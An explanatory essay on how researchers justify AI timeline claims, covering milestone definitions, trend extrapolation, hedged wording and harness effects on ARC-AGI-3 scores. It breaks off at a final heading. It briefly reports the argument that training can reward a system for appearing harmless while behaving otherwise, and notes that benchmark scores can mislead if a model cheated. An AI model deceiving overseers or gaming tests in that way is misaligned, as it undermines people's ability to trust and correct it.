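# How AI researchers justify timeline claims about advanced AI from recent capability progress

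## What a timeline claim says and what has to support it

A timeline claim is a statement about when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a named level of ability, called a milestone, or how likely it is to do so by a given date. The most common milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though authors define it differently. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Some authors start from expert surveys or estimates of the brain's computing power, but many now argue from what the newest systems can do and how fast that is changing.

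Claims in circulation in November 2026 lie more than twenty years apart:

- Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.
- OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.
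- The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which the institute surveyed in spring 2026, put AGI at 2050, on the assumption that it arrives before 2100.

The gap partly reflects real disagreement about the pace of progress. It also reflects different milestones, since an AI that can do AI research is a narrower milestone than one that outperforms most professionals in every desk job. OpenAI's date is a target, so it reflects what the company intends and only indirectly what it expects.

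### The chain of inference

Anyone who uses recent progress to predict when AI will reach a milestone takes roughly the same steps. They start with recorded test results, choose a measure on which to plot them, and find a trend. They then decide what value would count as reaching the milestone and extend the trend to find when it gets to that value. Most authors go on to use the date, for example to argue for a law or a pause.

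Models here are large neural networks that companies train on text and other data. The most capable ones at any given time are called frontier models. Evaluators use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare models. They run each model inside a harness, which is software that provides tools and memory and sets the number of attempts.

The forecast for 2027 contains every link of the chain:

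| Link | In the forecast by Lifland and colleagues | What kind of thing it is |
|---|---|---|
| Observed result | Benchmark scores of models at the AI company Anthropic, some of them unreleased | Observation |
| Measure | An index that combines the scores; the forecasters add a scale for "research taste", skill at choosing what to try | Assumption that the measure tracks the ability that matters |
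| Trend | Since October 2025 the index has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before | Observation up to the last data point, assumption beyond it |
| Threshold | The level of research skill that makes a superhuman AI researcher | Assumption |
| Date | 2027 | Inference from everything above |
| Use | A call to pause or slow frontier development | Judgement about risks and values |

Readers may have to take even the observations on trust. The scores reached the public through METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He also wrote that AI is speeding up Anthropic's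 research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

The scores show what an existing system did under stated conditions. A superhuman AI researcher does not exist yet, so people can only assume or infer its abilities. The argument moves from demonstrated to hypothetical capability where the trend line extends past the last data point, and readers can easily miss this shift on a smooth curve.

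The choice of measure adds further assumptions. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score, and AECI, the index in the table, is Anthropic's internal version of it. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Authors who use time horizons tend to quote a doubling time, which is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. Any of these numbers can rise faster than practical ability if the tests have poor external validity, meaning that their results do not hold outside the tests.

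Uplift and AI-attributable acceleration are easy to confuse. Uplift is how many times more productive people are with AI than without it, and AI-attributable acceleration is the part of a speedup in AI progress that AI itself causes. Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated their own uplift at around 12 times, The Indian Express reports, while METR found that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as a year earlier, from all causes combined.

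The threshold has the least evidence behind it, because no system has reached the milestone and nobody knows what score corresponds to it. An error in the threshold matters less when the trend is fast. If a measure stands at *M*, gains *g* points a year and has to reach a threshold *T*, the wait is (*T* − *M*) / *g* years. Setting the threshold 10 points too low therefore makes a forecast one year early if the index gains 10 points a year, and five years early if it gains 2. For a quantity that doubles every *D* months, the wait is *D* × log₂(*T*/*M*) months, so setting the threshold at half its true value makes the forecast early by one doubling time. This is one reason forecasters who expect rapid progress can place quite different milestones within months of each other.

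The last link, from a date to a recommendation, requires further premises. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause because they also argue that companies are not on track to align such a system (get it to pursue the aims its developers intend) and that China could probably steal the recipe for training it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, point out that two decision-makers can accept identical forecasts and still act differently, because a government official and a venture capitalist may weigh security against innovation differently.

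### How the choice of milestone moves the date

A 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues discuss, gives an idea of the size of the effect. The median estimate was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour.

The same label can have different definitions, even within one work. Sarma and colleagues describe high-level machine intelligence in their summary as machines that outperform humans at every task, but in their chapter on definitions, citing an older survey, as systems that carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. A reader who sees only the label cannot tell which definition the respondents had in mind.

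Some of the 69 years comes from the difference between having a capability and using it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it has measurable effects on society. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector lagged adoption by two to four decades. Sarma and colleagues doubt that this precedent fully applies to AI, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launching. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists other events that people try to date when they discuss "timelines": AI taking over AI research, the first large impact in the physical world, and a point of no return after which human decisions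 no longer change the outcome.

The forecast date also depends on which people AI is compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, would compare it with a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. The Forecasting Research Institute requires AI to be better than the 90th-percentile professional. Lifland and colleagues require it to be better than the top human experts for the highest milestone they date. Someone would call a system AGI for meeting any of these standards, but it could meet the first years before the last.

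Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Better definitions would therefore not remove all the disagreement about timelines.

### The definitions in use, and whether anyone could check them

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues (2023) praise this definition for focusing on what a system can do rather than how it does it, and for offering economic value as a possible measure. They also find gaps in it, because some tasks that require intelligence have no clear economic value, and a system produces economic value only once someone deploys it. A fully capable system might therefore fail to meet the definition because legal or social reasons prevent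 its deployment.

To check the definition, someone would have to list the work, weigh it, decide what share counts as "most" and then test a system on it. OpenAI's GDPval, a test of economically valuable tasks across 44 occupations, is a step in that direction. But Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* notes that the tasks are one-shot. They fall well short of a whole job that a person holds for months.

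**Levels of AGI.** Morris and colleagues, then all at Google DeepMind, wanted to replace the single finishing line with a scale. Their scheme has one axis for generality, narrow or general, and one for performance against adults who have the relevant skill. Above level 0, which is no AI at all, the levels run as follows:

| Level | Performance | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | ChatGPT and its rivals |
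| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | None |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans (superintelligence) | None |

A general system reaches a level only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. The scheme helps compare definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues thought level 2 fitted many earlier notions of AGI, while the definition in OpenAI's charter was closer to level 4, so two people who both write "AGI by 2030" may be predicting systems two levels apart.

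Morris and colleagues acknowledged that their framework was incomplete as a test, because nobody could use it to classify a system unambiguously without a standard set of tasks. There was still no such set in 2026. Burnell and colleagues, several of them from the same company, write that there is no clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI. They propose profiling systems on ten mental faculties, but they report large gaps in the available benchmarks for attention, learning, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and social cognition. They think even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample of people captures everything humans can do.

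*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as a well-educated adult's. It scores AI systems on ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, each weighted 10%, using adapted versions of the kinds of tests psychologists give people. On this scale, where 100% is AGI, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

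Anyone can apply this definition, which makes it an improvement on the charter's. But graders score systems by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to reach different totals. They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% with no long-term memory.

The published total score rose 30 points in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. A straight line through the two scores reaches 100% around the start of 2029. Hendrycks and colleagues make no such forecast, and their figures for the separate abilities are a strong reason against it. Three of the ten abilities did not change between the two models, with long-term memory storage staying at 0 points, memory retrieval at 4 and speed at 3. If those three do not improve, full marks on the other seven would bring the total to only 77%. The line passes 77% in the spring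 of 2027, and any gain after that would have to come from the three abilities that have shown no improvement.

**Metaculus** is a forecasting website where members of the public predict, among other things, when "weakly general" AI and "general" AI will arrive. Its questions need concrete criteria so that they can be resolved, which makes these milestones the easiest to check of any discussed here. They are also narrower. Sarma and colleagues judge that the criteria, some of which include a robotics threshold, set a lower bar than many common definitions of AGI, and that this probably makes the dates on such platforms earlier than those from surveys with broader wording. Resolving a Metaculus question will therefore not show whether AI meets most other definitions of AGI.

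The AI Futures Project estimates dates for a series of milestones, beginning with the automation of AI research. The first is the automated coder, which can take over an AI company's programming. The second is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which Lifland and colleagues place roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI systems alone for its research than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The third is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

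They follow this order because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, each of which speeds up the next step. Hendrycks and colleagues define a related milestone, "recursive AI", as AI that conducts all AI research and development without human input. A company might prefer its AI researchers to the best humans and still keep people in charge of them, so the two milestones need not arrive together.

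The SAR is hard to verify from outside. Its definition depends on a choice between all of a company's AI and none of it, which no company is likely to face. Staff might form an opinion about which they would pick, but outsiders would have to infer the answer from the pace of progress, which forecasters also use to predict the milestone.

### Milestones that someone declared met

The launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 produced the clearest case so far. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments designed to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Astra achieved this with a specialised harness and scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral one. The ARC Prize Foundation, which organises the benchmark, was impressed by the model but held that saturating the benchmark,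 or reaching scores too high to distinguish between systems, does not prove AGI, because closed and predictable puzzles lack the open-ended complexity of the real world.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, nevertheless suggested at the launch that people may one day say AGI was created around the time of Astra. The charter's definition of AGI was still in force. According to Tech Trenches, a commentator's hostile newsletter, the launch materials did not show how Astra meets that definition and contained no GDPval score. Tech Trenches concedes that a score would not have settled whether Astra meets it.

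Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology were to last until AGI arrived, and in 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. In February 2026 both companies stated that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, as the software developer Simon Willison records on his blog. Two months later they rewrote the deal so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run through 2030 regardless of technological progress, and at the Astra launch Brockman said there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". The change removed the main practical reason for anyone outside OpenAI to judge whether AGI had arrived.

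If a milestone is defined loosely enough, it has already been reached. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, has said that AGI already exists, and R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that his working definition is an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Other claims leave the milestone undefined. When Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk announced in the summer of 2026 that the "singularity" had come, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that "none of them has actually defined what they mean", as quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. He also argued that the claim was false on any reading, but his first objection is more damaging to a timeline claim because without a definition there is no event to date.

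### "Possible by", "more likely than not by" and "if the trend holds, by"

Authors who forecast the same milestone can mean different things by the same date. "Possible by 2027" means only that the probability is too large to ignore. That could be 5% or 40%, and it can be enough reason to prepare. "More likely than not by 2027" means the probability is above 50%, so the median of the forecast falls in that year or earlier. "If the trend holds, by 2027" only extrapolates the trend, and gives no probability unless the author adds how likely the trend is to hold.

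Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that naively extrapolating METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement possibly less than a year away. He adds that the extrapolation could fail if the estimates are wrong, bottlenecks appear, or the companies stop. In his later post, he puts his own probability of an SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He thinks it is a clear mistake to ignore the possibility of superintelligence in 2027, but he also worries that others have begun to treat that possibility as the baseline.

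The forecast by Lifland and colleagues combines three kinds of claim. Their separate extrapolations, which land between mid-2027 and mid-2028, are claims about where trends lead. Their overall judgement that an SAR will "likely" arrive in 2027 is a claim that this is more likely than not. They give 35–65% for TED-AI before 2028, and because that range spans 50%, their joint claim amounts to "possible by".

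Their judgement about the SAR is also conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. Dropping such a condition can lower the probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by some date if nobody slows development, thinks there is a 70% chance that nobody will, and believes that a slowdown would push the milestone past the date. The unconditional probability is then 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, so the milestone is no longer "more likely than not" by that date. The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 is also conditional, since it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Giving some weight to a later arrival, or to none, moves the unconditional median past 2050.

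Some statements fit none of the three forms. OpenAI has written that AI doing AI research will become the determining factor in the pace of progress "within the next few years", but it gave no specific date or measure for checking the claim later. Claims also tend to lose their qualifications as they are repeated, and sometimes the original source drops them. Lifland and colleagues state both their probability and their condition in the opening paragraphs of their post, but its title, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, includes neither.

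## How published papers word and ground their timeline claims

Papers on AI safety and policy usually give a date or range of dates for advanced AI in a sentence or two near the start, to explain why their subject needs attention. They rarely set out to forecast anything. Five works from 2022 to 2026 show how researchers word these sentences and what evidence they offer.

The two oldest papers are mainly of historical interest. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argued that AGI trained with the methods of the time could learn to pursue goals that conflict with human interests. A revised version also discusses systems from 2023. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called for more safety research and for regulation of the most capable AI. *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

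In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from AGI, along with five assumptions about how AI will develop. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) summarised research on the capabilities and risks of AI for governments in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI could compress years of AI progress into months or less by taking over research and development (R&D). The paper's 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It is listed as a working paper in the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

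### The sentences that carry the claim

| Work | Milestone | Wording | Latest date covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo and colleagues | AGI, at or above human level on a wide range of cognitive tasks | "within the coming years or decades, we may develop" it | None |
| Bengio and colleagues, *Science* | Generalist AI that outperforms people in many critical domains | People must "take seriously the possibility" that it comes "within the current decade or the next" | End of the 2030s |
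| Shah and colleagues | "Powerful AI systems" | "we find it plausible that they will be developed by 2030" | 2030 |
| Bengio and colleagues, safety report | AI that completes software projects lasting days | It "could" happen by the end of the decade if a trend continues | 2030 |
| Chan and colleagues | Automation of AI R&D projects that last months | "Some tentative extrapolations of recent trends suggest" it | Mid-2028 |

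Ngo and colleagues write that the rapid pace of recent advances "highlights" the "possibility" that people "may" develop AGI, and they give no end date. No event could therefore prove their sentence wrong. They claim only that progress gives people a reason to think about AGI, which is much weaker than claiming that progress makes AGI likely.

The range in *Science* has an end, but "must take seriously" describes how people should respond, so the sentence is only a "possible by" claim. Shah and colleagues call a single year "plausible" right after saying they are "highly uncertain", and they attach no number to either phrase. Their sentence does not define "powerful", but the paper as a whole, including its detailed discussion of timelines, focuses on level 4 of the scale by Morris and colleagues, the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

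In the body of their paper, Chan and colleagues use "some", "tentative" and "suggest" in a single sentence to hedge their date for AI automating months-long research projects. In the abstract, they make a broader claim without those hedges, writing that AI is "on track" to take over most AI R&D within a few years. The endnote supporting the hedged sentence is about the length of tasks AI can complete in tests, not the automation of research projects. Chan and colleagues connect the two by noting that many projects take several months.

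### Five kinds of support

Authors support such claims by listing recent results, citing a trend or experts, pointing to growth in computing power and investment, or just noting that the milestone is possible. Most papers combine several of these.

**Recent results.** Ngo and colleagues list human-level play in the games StarCraft 2 and Diplomacy, along with gains in learning from fewer examples, transferring skills between tasks and reasoning in several steps. Results like these can refute a claim that machines will never do something, and they can show that systems are becoming more general. But they don't provide a rate of progress, and they give little indication of how much remains to be done. The authors also choose which results to list. Games have fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike most work.

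The list by Chan and colleagues is much closer to the milestone they want to date. They report that the best systems complete AI R&D tasks that take experts hours to days, up from tasks of a few seconds in 2023. In one early demonstration, an automated pipeline came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. They warn in an endnote that workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. They also list failures, without which a reader could not judge the remaining distance. For example, GPT-6 cannot complete some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers solve in hours or days.

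**A trend** supplies the missing rate, which gives a date if the trend continues. The choice of trend can matter more than any other part of the argument. The safety report and the paper by Chan and colleagues appeared seven months apart, and both draw on METR's research on time horizons. In the report, Bengio and colleagues use a doubling time of seven months, measured over six years at an 80% success rate, and extrapolate to AI completing projects that last days by the end of the decade. Chan and colleagues use the faster pace since 2024, a doubling about every three months, and extrapolate to AI completing tasks that last several months by mid-2028. Over 28 months, the slower rate multiplies task length by 16 and the faster one by about 650.

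Chan and colleagues do not state a success rate in their endnote. The omission matters because in 2025 the best systems could handle tasks of about 2.5 hours at a 50% success rate but only 20 to 30 minutes at 80%. Bengio and colleagues add that even 80% is probably too low for many professional uses.

Citing an expert shows only what that expert believes, and papers don't always convey even that accurately. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper, says extinction risks "could occur very soon" and cites Yoshua Bengio's statement that loss of control to rogue AI could emerge in "as little as a few years" without precautions. Bengio's "as little as" marks the early end of a range, while the paper's own sentence gives no later end.

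In the abstract of their *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues refer to transformative progress "expected by many experts" but don't say how many experts or how likely they think it is. The safety report has a more useful example, a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong forecasting record. Because the study defined the event and reported a number for each group, readers can see how likely each group thought it was and how much they disagreed.

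The five works also share contributors, so their agreement is less independent than it can look, and citing them all as separate expert opinions counts some people more than once. Seven people, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, co-wrote both the *Science* paper and the paper by Chan and colleagues, and Bengio chaired the safety report. Sören Mindermann co-wrote three of the five works and advised on a fourth.

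**Computing power and investment.** In 2023, Bengio and colleagues reported that investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year, that chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective each year and that training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. Multiplied together, these rates increase effective compute (computing resources adjusted for efficiency gains) about tenfold a year. They also reported that technology companies had enough cash to scale up the latest training runs by a factor of 100 to 1,000. If spending tripled every year, companies would reach a factor of 100 in about four years and 1,000 in about six. The cash therefore supports growth at that rate until roughly the end of the 2020s, but the timeline claim covers another decade.

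Figures like these can show that much larger training runs are affordable and physically possible, but not what the resulting systems will be able to do. In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues discuss scaling laws, which are observed relationships between a model's compute and data and its performance on technical measures. These laws have held over a wide range of model sizes, but they do not predict how useful a model will be. For example, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it improved by about as much as the laws predicted. Investment may also fall if revenue disappoints, which would slow the growth in compute.

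**Bare possibility.** *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) states in its conclusion that AI "could surpass human intelligence in nearly all respects relatively soon". The sentence gives no date or probability. A possibility can be enough to justify research into a severe risk, but it gives no reason to expect this in 2030 rather than 2060.

Ngo and colleagues defend this kind of reasoning. They accept the need for caution about phenomena that nobody has clearly observed or formalised, but give three reasons to analyse them anyway: nobody can formally verify how a neural network will behave, new behaviours can appear with little warning, and rapid progress makes it more urgent to anticipate severe risks. The first two reasons apply regardless of when AGI arrives. The third assumes that AGI may arrive soon, so it cannot be evidence for that. To make their discussion less vague, Ngo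 and colleagues justify many claims in endnotes and assume one concrete method for training AGI.

### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

Shah and colleagues explain what they assume and why more fully than the other authors do, and in some cases they say what they would do if an assumption turned out to be wrong.

Shah and colleagues first assume that developers will keep building frontier AI in broadly the current way, by adding compute and data, relying on learning and search, and finding more efficient algorithms. This would be false if progress stalled or a new approach took over. As evidence against a stall, they point out that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, faster than mobile phone adoption or genome sequencing grew at their peaks. They also rely on a 2024 analysis by Jaime Sevilla and others, who examined limits from electricity, chips,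 data and the minimum time that computations take to pass through a large network, and concluded that none would prevent a training run in 2030 with 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's. As evidence against a new approach taking over, Shah and colleagues cite the money and trained staff already committed to the current one, and the lack of any mature rival that they know of.

The argument that progress will not hit a wall has two gaps. First, companies would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Shah and colleagues think this is plausible because labour earns more than half of the world's income, which creates an enormous incentive to automate it. Second, the spending would have to produce enough capability. The evidence for this is mostly the track record of scaling, and Shah and colleagues claim only that more compute will bring "meaningful increases" in capability, which could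 still leave AI short of the 99th percentile. They chose to look five years ahead, to 2030, partly because that is as far as they could make informed estimates of compute, data and efficiency. They do not calculate when those inputs would produce the milestone.

The second assumption is that AI will not stop improving when it reaches the level of the best humans. The top chess program in 2024 had a rating of 3643, against a human record of 2882, which implies that the program would take about 98.8% of the points in a match. Shah and colleagues also cite Go, protein structure prediction, and a trend towards systems that can do many different tasks. They looked for a principled reason why progress should stop at human level and found none. However, their examples of superhuman ability are all narrow tasks with clear right answers or winners, so a human ceiling could still exist for work that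 is harder to score.

The third assumption is that timelines are uncertain, so early dates are plausible. Shah and colleagues support it with the wide range of forecasts and the poor record of technological prediction. In 1970 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that an intelligent machine would be built in 1993, give or take ten years. A review of 95 predictions about AI made before 2015 found that experts contradicted one another and that their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

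This is good evidence for uncertainty, but weaker evidence for 2030 in particular. Shah and colleagues say the best support for short timelines is a Metaculus forecast that gave an 80% probability of AI passing a certain Turing test by 2029. To pass, an AI has to convince at least two of three judges, in two-hour interviews, that it is human. A system could do that without matching the 99th percentile of skilled adults at most work. Researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast is closer to the right kind of milestone, since it concerns AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. Her median was 2052 in 2020 and 2040 in 2022, when she gave a 15% probability by 2030. "Plausible" is a fair word for 15%, but many readers would take it to mean a higher probability.

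The fourth assumption is that AI could speed up AI research enough to set off a feedback loop. Shah and colleagues use a model from growth economics. If *A* is the quality of AI software and *I* is the amount of research effort, then

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *I*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

where *θ* is a constant, *λ* measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of compute. Better software then provides proportionally more research effort, so *I* is a constant times *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). Progress accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β*, or in other words if the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1.

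The data do not settle whether the value is above 1. Shah and colleagues report an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, where the data are best. In the other fields they discuss, the median estimates were above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. Chan and colleagues, writing 17 months later, had newer estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but the 90% intervals for two of the three extend well below 1.

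Chan and colleagues use the average of those estimates, in which *λ* − *β* is 0.39, to calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. The result is sensitive to *λ* − *β*, which nobody can measure well. If it were 0.1, the same calculation would give about five years. Both figures count from the point when AI has fully automated AI research, and the model does not estimate when that will happen. Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates of *r* may be too high because they come from a period when compute was also growing quickly. Both papers acknowledge that the model ignores the compute that researchers need for experiments.

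The last assumption is that general capabilities will rise fairly smoothly as compute, data and research effort increase. Shah and colleagues found that large jumps are rare in the history of other technologies. They also cite David Owen, who could predict scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in compute. On individual tasks, they found only a few cases in which performance went from chance to above 90% in one step, and both of their examples involved roughly a tenfold or greater increase in compute.

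An error of 20 points is large for deciding whether a system has crossed a threshold. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that a better way of using an existing model could suddenly raise its abilities without new training. Most importantly for dates, the assumption relates capability to inputs and not to time. If AI begins to supply the research effort, inputs could surge within months, and progress that is smooth relative to research effort would be abrupt in calendar time.

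### What a twenty-year delay would change

The argument by Ngo and colleagues depends more on how developers build AGI than on when. They assume that developers first train a model on large amounts of data and then adjust it with rewards learned from human feedback. They argue that this method would reward a system for appearing harmless, even where its real behaviour differs. The argument would be just as strong if developers still used the method in the 2040s, but twenty more years would give them time to change it. Ngo and colleagues expect a similar analysis to apply to several related techniques, but a more radical change would require a new argument.

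Writing in *Science*, Bengio and colleagues designed their main policy proposal to handle disagreement about dates. They want rules that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones" and relax if progress is slow. If the milestones came late, the rules would stay in place but have little effect until then. They also call on companies and public funders to immediately devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, which is harder to justify if the milestones are decades away. They argue that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early, but they don't estimate the harm in either case.

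Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar division. Governments can base changes in workforce policy on effects they observe in the labour market, whatever they believe about AGI. For other plans, they suggest triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

The priorities in the plan by Shah and colleagues would change most clearly if there were twenty more years to prepare. Because powerful AI might arrive by 2030, they concentrate on safety measures that developers could add quickly to current systems, and set aside foundational research that could take many years but might offer stronger guarantees. They already consider that research worth funding, and with the extra time it could become the main effort. Many of their techniques for monitoring and testing AI would still be useful if developers were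 still building AI in the current way.

The safety report would need the least revision, since Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations and do not commit to one trajectory. They present four scenarios for 2030, developed with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and describe all of them as plausible. In the first, progress stalls, much as the speed of passenger aircraft levelled off after 1960, and AI remains unreliable at tasks that take people hours. In the second, progress slows and AI becomes a useful assistant. In the third, it continues and AI can do many digital tasks that take a professional a month. In the fourth, it accelerates until AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. The first two are compatible with a long delay. The report gives no probabilities for the scenarios to help a policymaker choose between plans.

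Chan and colleagues rely on an early date more than any of the others. The mechanism they describe would work the same way in 2048 as in 2028, since it begins only when AI can do the research, but their call for urgent action would be much weaker if the later date were right. Governments would still have reason to adopt one recommendation immediately, which is to require AI companies to report how much of their research AI performs and how fast their systems are improving. Much of the evidence about whether the date is near exists only inside those companies, so governments that expected a long wait would need these reports to find out whether they were wrong.

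## Stating exactly what a recent result showed

If a forecaster misdescribes a recent result, the mistake carries over into the forecast. For example, the statement "GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3" is true, but readers can't work out from it how much better Astra is than the model before it unless they know which harness each model used. A score also depends on the exact model and its settings, the number of attempts, the money spent and the version of the tasks. It can mislead if the model saw the answers in training or cheated, and a company that tests its own product has reasons to choose a flattering setup.

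### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for Astra. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

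| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, are each the best of six and come from different effort settings. The setting hardly matters with the Provider Adapter, where all six scores are within about three points of each other. With the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the setting alone, and the best run was also the cheapest.

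The Standard score is the right one for comparing models from different companies, while the Provider Adapter score is closer to what Astra can do with its maker's own software. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including The Next Web itself, compared Astra's Provider Adapter score of 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Using Standard scores for both models gives an eightfold rise, while mixing the two kinds of score suggests almost thirteenfold.

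The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also gained from better software. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how retaining reasoning and condensing conversations affected its performance. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. If a chart plots 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 99.9% for Astra, some of the gap is therefore progress that GPT-5.6 Sol could have shown too.

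Claims that Astra matched humans need the same care. In a comment on OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation described it as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". He was referring to the number of actions it took to finish a level. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and calculated the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that Astra learns such games efficiently, but it does not compare Astra with experts or with people doing other kinds of work.

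In another experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code, and the model built map readers, planners and search programs for individual games. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because the human players had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad. Setups that wrap a model in extra software are common. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls the "refinement loop" the defining theme of the previous year's contest. In this loop, a program repeatedly improves its answer to a task using feedback.

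### Three time horizons for the same model

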